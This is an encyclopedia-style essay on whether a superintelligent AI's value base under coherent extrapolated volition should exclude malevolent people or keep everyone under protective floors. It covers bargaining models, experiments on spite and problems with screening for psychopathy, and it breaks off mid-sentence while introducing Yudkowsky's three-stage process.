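# Excluding malevolent people from an AI's value base, or including everyone under protective floors

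## Taking an AI's goals from everyone, including people who wish others harm

An AI's value base is the set of people whose wishes its designers use to compute its goals. The idea is part of a debate about a hypothetical superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, whose actions would shape everyone's future. If its builders gave it their own values and were wrong about what is good, everyone else would have to live with the mistake. Some proposals therefore include all of humanity in the value base, but the AI would then take some of its goals from people who want others to suffer.

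The two main remedies are exclusion and protective floors. Exclusion removes a person from the value base, so that none of their wishes count in setting the AI's goals. A floor keeps everyone in the value base but forbids certain outcomes, such as torture, no matter who wants them.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal for a value base of all humanity is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on the AI safety reference site Arbital, gives an example. A friend asks you for orange juice from the refrigerator. You find only lemonade, and you bring it because you think your friend would have asked for it if they had known what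 was there.

Missing facts are the easiest problem to correct. In the same article, a man who wants revenge on a rival family might give it up after a long talk about how revenge affects civilisations over time. Someone who sincerely believes they have good motives for campaigning to outlaw green shoes might stop after seeing a printout of their emotions that shows mostly bitterness towards people who wear them. LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of this discussion, has a separate page on extrapolated volition as a theory of what the word "right" means. CEV is a proposal about what to build, so a person could accept it as a fair arrangement without accepting that theory.

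*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) uses "coherent" to describe how the extrapolated volitions of billions of people combine. They cohere on a matter when many of them strongly agree, none strongly disagree, and they are predictable and free of self-contradiction. Where people do not agree, the AI should mostly not intervene. Nearly everyone, on reflection, would want the AI not to turn them into paperclips (the field's stock example of a machine with a worthless goal), but people have no such agreement about pizza toppings. On the Arbital account, the AI would therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips but would not interfere with their choice of toppings.

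This differs from a majority vote because the strength and clarity of preferences matter as well as the number of people who hold them. In Yudkowsky's example, a weak and confused preference held by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference held by 10 percent. He also wanted it to be easier to block something than to bring it about, and said the system should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'"

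The value base in the Arbital version is every human now alive. It includes small children, members of uncontacted tribes and others with no power to help or hinder the project, partly because "everyone alive" is a simple rule for rivals to agree on. It excludes animals and the dead, although the living could decide, on reflection, to give weight to either.

CEV is a proposal for a system in the distant future. According to Arbital's article on CEV, it is far too difficult to be the target of anyone's first attempt at a superhuman AI, since even phrases like "know more" are complicated and value-laden. The first such AI should do some limited task, and CEV is a candidate for what to do once the immediate danger has passed. In a note added to the article in 2023, Yudkowsky doubted that humans at their present level of intelligence should try to implement CEV at all.

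### How delegates could bargain

Numbers, strength and clarity all matter, but the 2004 essay has no formula for combining them. The Arbital article borrows one possible method from moral philosophy. In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) considered a person who does not know which moral theory is true. He imagined a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain, then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. For CEV, each person would have one delegate, who would bargain for that person's extrapolated wishes.

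Plain voting would spoil this, because any bloc with more than half the votes could ignore the rest. Bostrom's solution was a small deception in which the delegates act as if a lottery will decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes always wins. Newberry and Ord (2021) developed the scheme in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* and explained why it helps minorities. If even a few votes carry some chance of winning, everyone has a reason to offer the people casting them a deal. Bostrom gave the example of someone who assigns 90 percent probability to egoism and 10 percent to a theory on which everybody's happiness counts. That person might live selfishly in almost everything and still donate part of their income.

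The Arbital article applies the same reasoning to animals. A few people who care intensely about animal suffering could concentrate their influence on that one issue and prevail over a majority that hardly cares.

What the delegates get depends heavily on the negotiating baseline, which is what they assume will happen if they reach no agreement. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) give two reasons in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*. A deal is a contender only if it leaves no party worse off than the baseline would. And a party that stands to gain little from a deal is in a stronger position, because it loses little by walking away. In a wage dispute, the baseline is a fact about the world, perhaps a strike. Moral theories do not really bargain, so there is no such fact, and the theorist has to choose a baseline. The same seems true of simulated delegates for people, so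 the system's designer would have to decide what the delegates assume will happen if they fail to agree.

### Ten people, one of whom wants another to suffer

Suppose an AI's value base consists of ten people. One of them, Ann, wants another, Ben, to suffer. Her preference is spiteful, meaning that she wants another person harmed for its own sake. She expects no benefit from it and isn't bluffing to win a concession. Ben and the other eight want Ben to live in peace.

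Extrapolation might remove Ann's wish for Ben to suffer. Yudkowsky described a man called Fred who decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, when the real reason is hatred. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. With less hatred, he would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky did not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. Ann, however, might know the facts, have heard every argument, understand her own motives, and still want Ben to suffer. Such people may be rare, but the definition of extrapolated volition doesn't rule them out.

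Ben looks fairly safe under the 2004 account, since nine people object strongly and objections carry extra weight. But this protection is weaker than it sounds, because later in the same essay Yudkowsky moved his rules about agreement and influence out of the starting design and treated them as guesses about what humanity might choose afterwards.

If delegates bargain, Ben's safety depends on the baseline. An example with invented numbers can illustrate this. It leaves every other issue aside and assumes that the other eight mind Ben's suffering as much as he does.

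| Outcome | Value to Ann | Value to Ben and to each of the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| Ben lives in peace | 0 | 0 |
| Ben is in pain one day a week | 3 | −5 |
| Ben is in agony for life | 10 | −100 |

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt pick a deal using the Nash bargaining solution, the standard rule of bargaining theory. When the parties have equal weight, the solution is the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains over the baseline. Outcomes may include lotteries. The three baselines below follow suggestions in their paper, and the results follow from the numbers above by simple arithmetic.

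| Negotiating baseline | Ann starts at | Each of the others starts at | Deal under the Nash rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens to Ben | 0 | 0 | Ben lives in peace |
| One of the ten, drawn by lot, decides alone | 1 | −10 | An even chance of peace or of pain one day a week |
| Each party's own worst case | 0 | −100 | Pain one day a week, for certain |

The middle row represents Bostrom's imagined lottery. Ann has one chance in ten of being drawn, and she would choose agony, so she starts at 1 and the others start at −10. Her delegate refuses peace because it is worth only 0 to her. Pain one day a week is worth 3 to Ann and −5 to the others, so both sides prefer it to drawing lots. Ben's own delegate signs a deal that falls somewhere in between, under which Ben gets hurt half the time.

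In the bottom row, Ann's worst case is peace. Any deal that gives her no gain over peace makes the whole product zero, while the others' worst case is Ben's agony, so almost any deal is an improvement for them. Ann's and Ben's wishes are the same in the top and bottom rows, which differ only in what they assume happens if bargaining fails.

*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) raises this objection at the scale of all humanity, with a tiny group of fanatics in Ann's place. Yudkowsky agreed in his 2023 note on Arbital that the objection was more than enough reason not to start from the lottery.

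Giving up the lottery would create another problem. As Cederborg pointed out, Ann could then do nothing to Ben on her own, but any solid majority, however narrow, could do whatever it liked to everyone else. The bargaining rules also let a few people with intense wishes move many people with milder ones. This feature was supposed to protect animals, but it also helps Ann, because the rules don't test whether an intense wish is kind or cruel.

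### Exclusion and floors in the case of Ann and Ben

Exclusion removes Ann before the bargaining begins. The remaining nine people all want Ben to live in peace, so they have nothing to negotiate on that subject. But exclusion also means that any views Ann has about other things, such as her own medical care, her children's schooling or the future of her town, don't count in setting the AI's goals.

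Unlike exclusion, a floor keeps all ten people and removes some rows from the table of outcomes. If it forbids both the agony and the weekly pain, peace is the only row left, and Ann's delegate bargains about everything else on the same terms as the other nine. For this to work, the floor must also apply to the baseline. Otherwise the other delegates would still fear a lottery that could end in agony, and Ann's delegate could use that fear to bargain for something the floor permits.

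Excluding malevolent people and adding protective floors both depart from the original proposal. Yudkowsky considered similar ideas in 2004 and rejected them. He thought that writing a Bill of Rights into the starting design would amount to the programmers taking over the world, and he expected that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He did guess that humanity's extrapolated volition would add a Bill of Rights to whatever came next. He also disliked the idea of giving wiser and kinder people more weight, which is milder than exclusion, because it "smacks of disenfranchisement". He was willing to consider a different check, a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could stop the AI but not edit its goals.

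The later article on Arbital is less strict. It includes a fallback in case the people who built the system find the volition of all humanity intolerable. A second attempt would still start from everyone, but would discard the "parts" of people's extrapolated decision-making that would act with no concern for others if given unchecked power. That wording suggests removing some of a person's influence without excluding the person, so Ann might lose her wish about Ben but keep her say about the town.

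A remedy could protect Ben reliably and still wrong someone, so whether it treats Ann as an equal is a separate question. Exclusion protects Ben only if somebody correctly identifies Ann and everyone else who shares her wish. A floor protects him only from the harms its wording covers. If it forbids physical pain but not humiliation, Ann's delegate will ask for humiliation.

Whether excluding Ann wrongs her depends on what equality requires. Having moral standing means having interests that count morally for their own sake, which is different from having a say in the AI's goals. Ann could lose her say and keep her standing, since the nine people left in the value base may care what happens to her. The Arbital article similarly argues that leaving other mammals out of the value base does not mean their welfare is unimportant, because the humans in it can decide to protect them. But unlike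 those mammals, Ann can ask why her feelings about Ben should make her hopes for her children count for nothing.

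## Malevolent people and spiteful preferences are different things

Ann's spiteful wish about Ben is one of her thousands of preferences, and most of the others may be ordinary. Someone who wants to protect Ben could worry about the wish or about Ann herself. She is a malevolent person only if she has a lasting disposition to want or enjoy the harm of others. Spite and malevolence often occur together, but a man who is gentle with everyone else may hate his brother all his life, and a bully has many wishes that hurt nobody.

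### What makes a preference spiteful

Economists sometimes write spite as a formula. Let *a* be what Ann gets and *b* what Ben gets, and suppose that Ann's satisfaction is

*a* − *s* × *b*

If *s* is zero, Ann doesn't care how Ben fares. If it is negative, she is glad when he does well. If it is positive, she would pay to make him worse off. She would give up £1 to cost Ben £5 whenever *s* is more than one fifth, because his loss is then worth more to her than the pound.

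The formula describes her choices but not her reasons, and several other motives can lead to the same choice. One way to tell these motives apart is to ask what would make the person stop wanting the harm.

| Motive | What the person is after | What would end the wish to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Selfishness | A gain that happens to cost someone else | The same gain at nobody's expense |
| Indifference | Something unrelated, with harm as a side effect | A harmless method that is just as cheap |
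| Threat | A concession | Getting the concession, or being sure it will never come |
| Revenge | Getting even for a wrong | Learning that the target didn't do it |
| Punishment believed to be deserved | Justice | Learning that the target doesn't deserve it |
| Spite | The harm itself | Only a change in what the person wants |

A threat can look exactly like spite from the outside, since anyone making a threat has good reason to seem to mean it. But a blackmailer gains nothing by hurting someone if nobody will ever find out, whereas a spiteful person would still want that person harmed.

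Revenge is harder to classify. Some people want it to deter future attackers, which is ordinary self-protection. In Arbital's example, a man drops his feud with the Capulets after hearing what revenge does to civilisations, so he must have cared about those effects. But if he would still want the Capulets to suffer even when it deterred nobody, only his belief that they wronged him separates his wish from spite. Better information could end the wish if that belief is false, but if it is true, extrapolation may have nothing to correct, and the Capulets would be no safer from him than Ben is from Ann.

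Spite is also narrower than interference. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term "meddling preferences" for wishes about what other people do in a space that is properly theirs, such as their home or their body. His examples include being annoyed at a neighbour's stamp collection, or wanting a man called Jim to listen to Mozart because he would enjoy it more than bad television. Ann's wish is meddling too, but it is cruel, while the wish about Jim is kind. Carlsmith thinks other people's preferences deserve some weight just because they have them, but he gives sadists as one reason not to base a whole ethics on satisfying preferences.

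### A sadist, a zealot and a cruel ruler

A sadist enjoys other people's pain, so he is malevolent by definition, but his preferences may not be spiteful. If he would be happy with a machine that gave him the full feeling of dominating someone, with no victim, then he wants the feeling, and a victim is only a means to it. If he would turn the machine down because nobody is really in pain, his preference is spiteful.

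This question came up in the LessWrong comments on *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* (Habryka, 2026). Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, argued in the essay that even notorious rulers would probably want a decent world if they had time and help to reflect. One commenter suggested that sadists ultimately want the enjoyment, since they would probably stop if hurting people began to feel awful. Habryka replied that this reasoning would turn every preference into a preference for the pleasure of satisfying it, which he thought was wrong. The commenter then distinguished preferences that would outlast the pleasure, such as looking after one's children, from those that wouldn't, such as watching films. They put lording power over others in the second group, but added that they wouldn't bet the world on it.

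A zealot who thinks heretics deserve torment may take no pleasure in pain. He wants justice but is wrong about what it requires. *David Althaus's Shortform* lists fanatical ideologies as a danger separate from malevolent traits such as psychopathy and sadism. A comment on *Managing risks while trying to do good*, another LessWrong post, similarly argues that many of the worst things political movements have done were the work of people who sincerely tried to do good and largely achieved what they set out to do.

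If the zealot wants heretics to suffer only because God demands it, learning that there is no God should end the wish. Habryka found such zealotry frightening, but he thought it would take extraordinary commitment to go on believing in hell while knowing everything about the world. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on Habryka's essay, replied that the wish could outlast the belief, because a hell for the wicked might by then have become part of the zealot's picture of a just world. The zealot would then want the torment for its own sake, though he might never have enjoyed anyone's pain.

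Habryka's main example is the ruler. He drew on *The Dictator's Handbook*, which describes how leaders stay in power when they depend on a small group of supporters. Such a leader has to buy off cronies and crush rivals, whether or not he likes doing so. Habryka doubted that Putin loves faking elections or disposing of disloyal generals. If Putin could have everything he wanted without doing these things, he would have no reason to do them. On this account, the ruler is selfish, perhaps monstrously so, but he uses cruelty to get other things he wants.

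Several commenters thought the means could become an end in itself. One argued that people who practise ruthlessness for long enough come to value it and would defend it even when they no longer needed it. Another pointed out that Stalin's paranoia was how he prevented palace coups, so it may be impossible to remove it and keep the same man. A third described acquaintances, chosen for scholarships because of their "leadership potential", who loved crushing other people's wills. If these commenters are right, a ruler could start out with no spiteful preferences and acquire them while in power.

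### Dark traits and everyday sadism

Psychologists who study unpleasant personalities usually measure a few "dark" traits with questionnaires. The standard three are narcissism, Machiavellianism (a cynical, manipulative style) and psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness). Many researchers now add everyday sadism, the tendency of people who aren't criminals or patients to enjoy cruelty.

Scores on these traits tend to rise and fall together. In *The Dark Core of Personality*, Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler (2018) proposed that a single disposition underlies them all, a tendency to maximise one's own utility while "disregarding, accepting, or malevolently provoking" harm to others, along with beliefs that justify doing so. This definition combines three of the motives in the table. Disregarding harm is indifference, accepting it is selfishness, and only provoking it for its own sake is spite.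 Two people could get the same high score even if one would torture Ben and the other would never think about him, which is a problem for using such scores to decide whom to exclude.

Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) came closer to isolating spite in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*. They offered students a choice of unpleasant jobs, including cleaning toilets, putting a hand in ice water and dropping live bugs into a grinder. About a quarter chose to kill the bugs, and these students scored higher on sadism than the rest. A hidden barrier in the grinder kept the bugs alive. In a second experiment, participants could blast loud noise at an opponent who never retaliated. When they had to earn the chance by doing a boring task, sadism was the only dark trait that predicted who would do the task.

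Revenge and material gain don't explain that result, because the opponent had done nothing to deserve the noise and the sadists got no material reward for it. They also had to put in effort to do it. The result doesn't show whether they wanted the opponent to suffer or wanted the thrill, and someone who blasts a stranger with noise may be far from wanting him in agony for life.

Estimates of how common psychopathy is depend heavily on the test. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García et al., 2021) pooled studies of more than 11,000 adults and estimated an overall rate of about 4.5 percent, but only 1.2 percent in studies that used the Psychopathy Checklist, which a trained rater completes. Neither figure measures how common spite is, since a psychopath may be callous without wanting anyone to suffer.

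Habryka trusts this literature less than most people do. In replies under his essay, he wrote that whenever he looked into the evidence for people who intrinsically like hurting others, he found it disappointing, and that researchers seemed eager to find categorically evil people. He thought it likely that some people have no concern at all for *some* others, but doubted that anyone has none for *all* others, since most biological traits lie on a spectrum. The commenter Steven Byrnes replied that a spectrum isn't reassuring, because people's attitudes toward another person can range from compassion through indifference to delight in their pain, and some people will be at the bad end.

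Estimates of fanaticism have a similar problem. A post debated in the same discussion counted 200 to 250 million Christians, and more than 500 million people worldwide, as ideological fanatics. The post described fanatics as people who defend their ideology at all costs and are practically impossible to correct, but its count used support for ideological violence as a proxy. Habryka objected that nearly all of these people would change their minds if those around them did. A defender of the post conceded that the figure was too high for the strict description and guessed that perhaps a quarter of those Christians would fit it. Endorsing violence in a survey is also very different from wanting it for its own sake.

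### Paying to destroy other people's money

Instead of relying on questionnaires, economists have given people the chance to hurt a stranger financially. *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001) describes one of the first such experiments. Players in anonymous groups of four won money by betting, and the experimenters gave some of them extra money they hadn't earned. Everyone could then pay to "burn" the others' money, at a price of up to 25 pence for each pound destroyed.

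Nearly two thirds of the players burned some of the others' money. Anyone who burned at the top price would have an *s* of more than one quarter in the formula above if spite were the only motive, but it probably wasn't. Richer players lost more, and many burners, especially those who didn't get the bonus, seemed to care whether the others deserved what they had. Some of the burning therefore looks like envy or a rough sense of fairness. Players who expected to lose money to the others might also have wanted to retaliate in advance.

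Abbink and Sadrieh (2009) tried to remove these motives in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*. In their "joy-of-destruction game", two players each received money and decided at the same time how much of the other's to destroy. Destroying it earned them nothing. When each player could see what the other had done, players destroyed money in fewer than one in ten decisions. The rate was almost 40 percent in a version where chance also destroyed some money, so victims couldn't tell whether their partner was to blame.

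Players in that game met the same partner over several rounds, so those in the open version may have held back for fear of retaliation. Abbink and Herrmann (2011) removed this fear in *The Moral Costs of Nastiness* by having people play only once. Each player could pay a small amount to destroy a larger amount of a stranger's money. About 11 percent did so when the victim would know the loss was deliberate, and about 26 percent did so when it might have been due to chance.

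Nobody could retaliate in either version, so fear of retaliation can't explain the gap. If the two groups were otherwise alike, and nobody who would burn a stranger's money openly would refrain when hidden, then about 15% of people would burn it only when their choice was hidden. They may have wanted to do it all along but been ashamed to let the victim know. Or they may have had no settled wish to hurt anyone, and the randomness made them feel less responsible. If shame explains the gap, an AI that could see people's real preferences would find more spite than people show in public, but if the randomness explains it, much of the spite the AI found would depend on the circumstances in which it asked.

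Circumstances outside the laboratory matter as well. For *Resource Scarcity and Antisocial Behavior*, Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2014) ran the game with livestock farmers in southern Namibia. Farmers from an area with poor grazing destroyed money nearly twice as often as farmers from a neighbouring area with better land. This suggests that hardship and competition can make people nastier, and if so, abundance might make them less nasty.

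None of these experiments used a representative sample of a whole country. *Social Preferences and Redistributive Politics* (Fehr, Epper and Senn, 2024) sorted a broad sample of Swiss adults by how they divided real money between themselves and others. The three main groups were averse to inequality, altruistic and mostly selfish. Spiteful people were too few, or too scattered, to form a group. This kind of sorting can easily miss a type that makes up one percent of the population, so the result is evidence that spite is uncommon in everyday choices about money but doesn't show that it is absent.

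The studies suggest that spiteful behavior depends on both the person and the situation. Some people will work for the chance to hurt a stranger, though most won't. Yet the rate of destruction more than doubles when experimenters change only what the victim can find out. An exclusion rule based on past spiteful behavior would therefore exclude some people who were only in a bad situation, and miss others who would act spitefully but have never been tempted.

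### Whether spite survives reflection

CEV would use what people would want after extrapolation, so their present spite matters only if it would remain afterwards. Habryka thinks it rarely would. He uses "CEV" for a single person's extrapolated volition, although a commenter on his essay pointed out that "coherent" mainly refers to combining the volitions of many people.

Habryka argues that humans, even bad ones, have a lot in common. Putin has friends, and he probably loves some people, wants his country to prosper and shares most of his sense of beauty with everyone else. Habryka thinks that people overestimate how evil their enemies' leaders are, and that reaching the top selects for competence far more than for cruelty. He guessed that Putin is around the 90th percentile for evil. He doesn't claim that all minds become good as they become wiser, and he thinks most animals and AI systems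 would end up with very strange values.

He also argued that any remaining bad wishes would do limited damage. A ruler who wants admirers or defeated enemies on a cosmic scale would have the AI design minds for the purpose, and the best design probably wouldn't include the capacity to suffer. Habryka compared this with meat production, where the ideal cow is a mass of muscle and fat with no mind. A ruler who hates Bob could have him tortured on Earth forever, but would need very odd beliefs to want trillions of copies of Bob tortured too.

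One commenter noticed that Habryka applies the argument about design to suffering but not to happiness. If a dictator's ideal slaves would be too streamlined to suffer, his ideal friends might also be too streamlined to be happy. Habryka's argument depends on the dictator caring about the full richness of other people's happiness but not of their misery, and the essay gives little reason to expect that difference.

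The commenter Kaj Sotala thought that Habryka's picture of hatred was too intellectual. In his view, someone obsessed with hating Bob wouldn't consider theories of personal identity. He would be furious that Bob wasn't suffering more, and once Bob's pain had reached its limit, the only thing left to do would be to make more Bobs. Habryka answered that this sounded like a dysfunctional loop that people would want to escape if they thought about it. Sotala agreed that some would, but said that others would see that letting go of their hatred would mean less pain for Bob, and would use their reflection to make sure they never let go.

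Another commenter argued that people who enjoy torture for its own sake would find beauty and variety in it, and would want to explore new forms of cruelty as other people explore art. Habryka accepted that this case was much harder for him, but replied that such people are extremely rare. He guessed that there was about a 3 percent chance that Putin is one of them, and a more than 90 percent chance that his own overall conclusion about Putin was right.

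Other critics doubted that the reflection would happen. Putin might ask his AI for a longer life and better weapons without ever asking whether his values were good. Habryka replied that a man who had centuries ahead of him and understood the advantages of intelligence would have to work hard to stay the same. But he could become much more intelligent without questioning his values. The critics' objection is stronger against giving Putin an obedient AI than against CEV, where the AI works out what he would want on reflection whether or not he actually reflects.

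*Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* appeared on LessWrong as a reply on 6 May 2026. Much of the discussion below it was about whether people would protect their current values from change. One commenter expected some religious people to do so, to make sure they never lost their faith. He would want a milder safeguard for himself, perhaps a rule that his future self must persuade his present self before removing certain limits. Another commenter objected that a person can only prevent this kind of change by refusing to learn. On that view, a Hitler who never found out that his hatred was based on falsehoods would not have had his volition extrapolated.

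The disagreement depends on whether hatred would survive extrapolation, and the definition of extrapolated volition doesn't settle that. If extrapolation means knowing more whether one likes it or not, hatreds based on false beliefs should disappear. But if people also have a say in how the AI extrapolates them, which one commenter on Habryka's essay took to be part of Yudkowsky's idea, the man in Sotala's example who hates Bob can choose an extrapolation that preserves his hatred.

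Even full knowledge might not be enough. A commenter on the May reply compared values to coffee and beer, which most people dislike at first and enjoy later if they persist. People who never start and people who persist are both content, so two people with the same facts can end up with different stable tastes. Hitler might learn that all his reasons were false and still keep the hatred as a taste, because feeling superior is pleasant. The reply was that superiority is also a claim about the world, and he could learn that it was false too.

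One commenter guessed that about 1 percent of people have more sadism than empathy when they are under no pressure, and that the share might reach 10 percent among those who gain supreme power. The commenter started from a rough figure of 10 percent for psychopathy, which is more than twice the average that Sanz-García and colleagues found. Others questioned whether power attracts sadists. One argued that rising to the top may require hurting people but doesn't favour those who enjoy it, just as baseball requires running but doesn't favour people who love to run. The same commenter accepted that sadists might still seek power for what it would let them do.

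Habryka's optimism rests mostly on what humans have in common, biographies of powerful people and the incentives that rulers face. His critics point to known sadists and dictators, and draw on their own sense of how hatred works. The money-burning experiments give his view a little support, because they show that spite depends on circumstances, but they involve small sums and people who had no special chance to reflect. No one can yet measure an extrapolated preference. One commenter who had worked on proposals for CEV complained that it makes little sense to ask whether a particular person's result would be good without a precise definition of the procedure.

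Even if Habryka is right, Ben wouldn't be safe. The essay compares a future shaped by one bad man with an empty universe or one run on inhuman values. A future with Bob in torment on Earth and trillions of happy people elsewhere is easily better than either, and Ben is in Bob's position. A value base of all humanity also includes more than eight billion people, so if reflection removed spite from all but one in a million, about 8,000 would still have it.

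## Removing people from the value base

To exclude Ann, the AI's designers need a rule that distinguishes her from everyone else. The rule could be based on her personality, her past conduct, or what her extrapolated self would do with unchecked power. These criteria can give different results for the same person. Ann might get ordinary scores on a personality test, have a clean record, and still torment Ben as soon as nobody could stop her. A rule based on past conduct would exclude a ruler who has killed his rivals, but if the argument of *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* is right, he might treat people decently once he felt safe.

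Someone also has to apply the rule. People could screen each other with existing psychological tests before switching on the AI. Or they could leave the screening to the AI, because CEV as Yudkowsky imagined it already involves a detailed model of each person's mind. Lying on a questionnaire is much easier than fooling such a model. But the designers would still have to define what the AI should look for, and they would have no independent way to check its answers.

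### Testing for a malevolent personality

The obvious test to borrow is the Psychopathy Checklist, currently the PCL-R. As Jurjako, Malatesti and McMillan (2018) explain in *Psychopathy*, a rater gives a person 0, 1 or 2 points on each of 20 items, for a maximum of 40. The usual threshold for psychopathy is 30 in North America but 25 in many European countries. Someone with 27 points would therefore be removed from the value base under the lower threshold but not the higher one.

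Eight of the items are about character traits, such as superficial charm, lying, manipulation and lack of remorse. Ten are about signs of an unstable or antisocial life, such as impulsiveness, juvenile delinquency and a wide variety of crimes. The other two are promiscuity and many short marriages. None of the 20 is about wanting other people to suffer. A person with full marks for character, promiscuity and marriages would have only 20 points, so a remorseless manipulator with a steady job, good self-control and no criminal record can't reach either threshold.

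In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), Althaus and Baumann wanted to keep malevolent people out of power, meaning people with very high levels of psychopathy, sadism, narcissism or Machiavellianism. Such people usually get a diagnosis only if they run into serious trouble or a court sends them to a therapist. The patient and charming ones avoid both, so much of the research on psychopaths describes prisoners. Althaus and Baumann thought these patient, charming people were probably more dangerous than those who score highly on every malevolent trait. *Reimagining Malevolence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly warns that current tests find the people whose harm is most visible. Very violent people may do less damage in the long run, because others tend to lock them up or kill them.

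The most dangerous people have the strongest reasons to cheat on a test for malevolence. As Althaus and Baumann pointed out, a clever person can lie in an interview or on a questionnaire. Cheating is harder if the examiners ask friends and former colleagues, but a manipulative person may have charmed them or may bribe them. Brain scans might one day detect pleasure at the sight of someone in pain, but scientists would have to develop the scans on people already known to be malevolent, most of whom are known because they got caught.

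The checklist is also less consistent in ordinary use than in research. Palo Alto University's *PCL-R Demonstrates Inadequate Field Reliability and Validity* summarises a 2017 study by Inge Jeandarme and colleagues. They collected scores from prison and hospital files in Flanders, for offenders whom courts had found not guilty by reason of insanity. The files contained 74 repeat scores, and agreement between raters on the total score was .42, where 1 is perfect. In controlled research, it is usually between .86 and .94.

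The scores didn't predict reoffending well either. On the ten items about an unstable life, a randomly chosen offender who reoffended within two years would score higher than one who didn't a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The eight items about character, which come closest to malevolence, didn't predict reoffending at all.

Scores diverge further when two sides are fighting over the result. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges* describes research on "adversarial allegiance", the tendency of expert witnesses to lean towards the side that hired them. The choice of examiner may affect a score almost as much as the offender's character. A hearing on whether a superintelligence's goals should reflect someone's wishes would have much higher stakes than a parole case, and every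 rival group would want its own examiners.

Researchers also disagree about whether the checklist finds the right people. Jurjako and colleagues summarise an argument by Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen that its criteria may be too broad, so that many people in studies of psychopaths aren't psychopaths. This could explain why researchers have trouble confirming the moral deficits that psychopaths are supposed to have. Early experiments suggested that psychopaths couldn't tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention, but later ones didn't replicate that result. Even if Larsen is wrong, psychopathy may leave moral judgment largely intact. In both cases, a high score is weak evidence that a person's extrapolated volition would ignore everyone else.

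### Screening eight billion people

Even a much better test would make many mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 percent of 8 billion people are malevolent, and that the test catches 90 percent of them and clears 95 percent of everyone else.

| | Malevolent | Not malevolent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test excludes them | 72 million | 396 million | 468 million |
| Test keeps them in | 8 million | 7,524 million | 7,532 million |
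| Total | 80 million | 7,920 million | 8,000 million |

Only about 15 percent of the 468 million people it excludes are malevolent, because there are 99 harmless people for every malevolent one. Wrongly excluding 5 percent of the harmless people removes nearly five times as many people as there are malevolent people in the world.

For even half of its exclusions to be correct, the test would have to clear about 99.1 percent of harmless people. The 1 percent figure is a guess, since nobody knows how common lasting malevolence is. If the true figure were one in a thousand, the original test would exclude about 407 million people, fewer than 2 percent of them malevolent.

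The designers could test everyone twice and exclude only those who failed both times. If the errors on the two tests were unrelated, about 20 million harmless people would lose their say instead of 396 million, but the tests would miss about 15 million malevolent people instead of 8 million. The errors would probably be related, though, because someone who can fool one examiner can often fool another, and a cold, awkward person may make a bad impression on both.

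These invented figures assume more accuracy than the Flemish study found. The imaginary test would rank a malevolent person above a harmless one about 93 percent of the time, counting ties as half. The comparison is loose, because predicting crime is different from detecting a wish to harm. But nobody has shown that an existing test can detect such a wish with close to that accuracy across the whole population.

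How much the errors matter depends on what the test is for. Althaus and Baumann had leaders in mind, and they compared screening to the background checks governments run before granting access to top-secret files. They also wanted to screen the people whose judgments guide the training of very powerful AI systems. Someone wrongly rejected in these cases loses a job, and plenty of other candidates can fill it. But no one can replace the 396 million people whom the imaginary test wrongly removes from the value base. The 8 million it misses stay in, and if the delegates bargain from a bad baseline, a small group can get far more than its proportional share.

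### Judging people by what they have done

A rule based on past conduct avoids some of these difficulties because it relies on acts that courts and historians can investigate. It also avoids Althaus and Baumann's objection that personality tests may discriminate against people for traits they were born with and can't change.

Conduct sometimes reveals motive too. After the 1944 attempt on his life, Hitler ordered the plotters hanged with piano wire and had their deaths filmed. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, said Hitler loved the film and had it shown over and over. Rewatching the deaths did nothing to protect his power, though the executions themselves may have. Althaus and Baumann also describe Mao's pleasure at watching torture. They caution that observers may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm and overlook the same signs in leaders who did good.

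Few people leave evidence like this. Ann has never touched Ben, so a rule about conduct would not exclude her, and small children have no record at all. Circumstances also affect conduct, as they did in the money-burning experiments. Under a dictatorship or in a civil war, anyone unwilling to betray or kill is at a disadvantage.

The designers could limit the rule to people who have tortured others or ordered mass murder. This would wrongly exclude few people, but it would remove so few malevolent people that Ben would be hardly any safer. If they extended the rule to every violent crime, they would exclude people who got into a bar fight at nineteen and people whom corrupt courts had framed.

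### Yudkowsky's three-stage process

Personality and past conduct are indirect evidence of what someone would do if nothing held them back. One proposal addresses this directly. It comes from a worry in Yudkowsky's 2004 essay that only 20 percent of people might turn out to be nice after extrapolation. The other 80 percent would be too selfish to vote for anything that hurt themselves, but they might vote to let anyone with enough computing power create and torture innocent beings, because no voter would be a victim. They might also vote to disenfranchise the nice 20 percent.

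Arbital calls this the "selfish bastards" problem. In its version, Fred is paying Grace to build an AI that follows CEV. They discover that 90 percent of humanity, even after extrapolation, would happily let people own artificial minds as slaves, as long as they themselves were among the owners. The usual reasons for sharing control then fail. Giving the 90 percent a share out of fairness would be unfair to the slaves. Bargaining wouldn't protect the slaves, because the majority would enjoy being "God-Emperors" so much that it would outbid everyone who objected.

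Fred and Grace could take control themselves, or look at the result and edit it, but both would tempt them to impose their own wishes. Yudkowsky's alternative has three stages:

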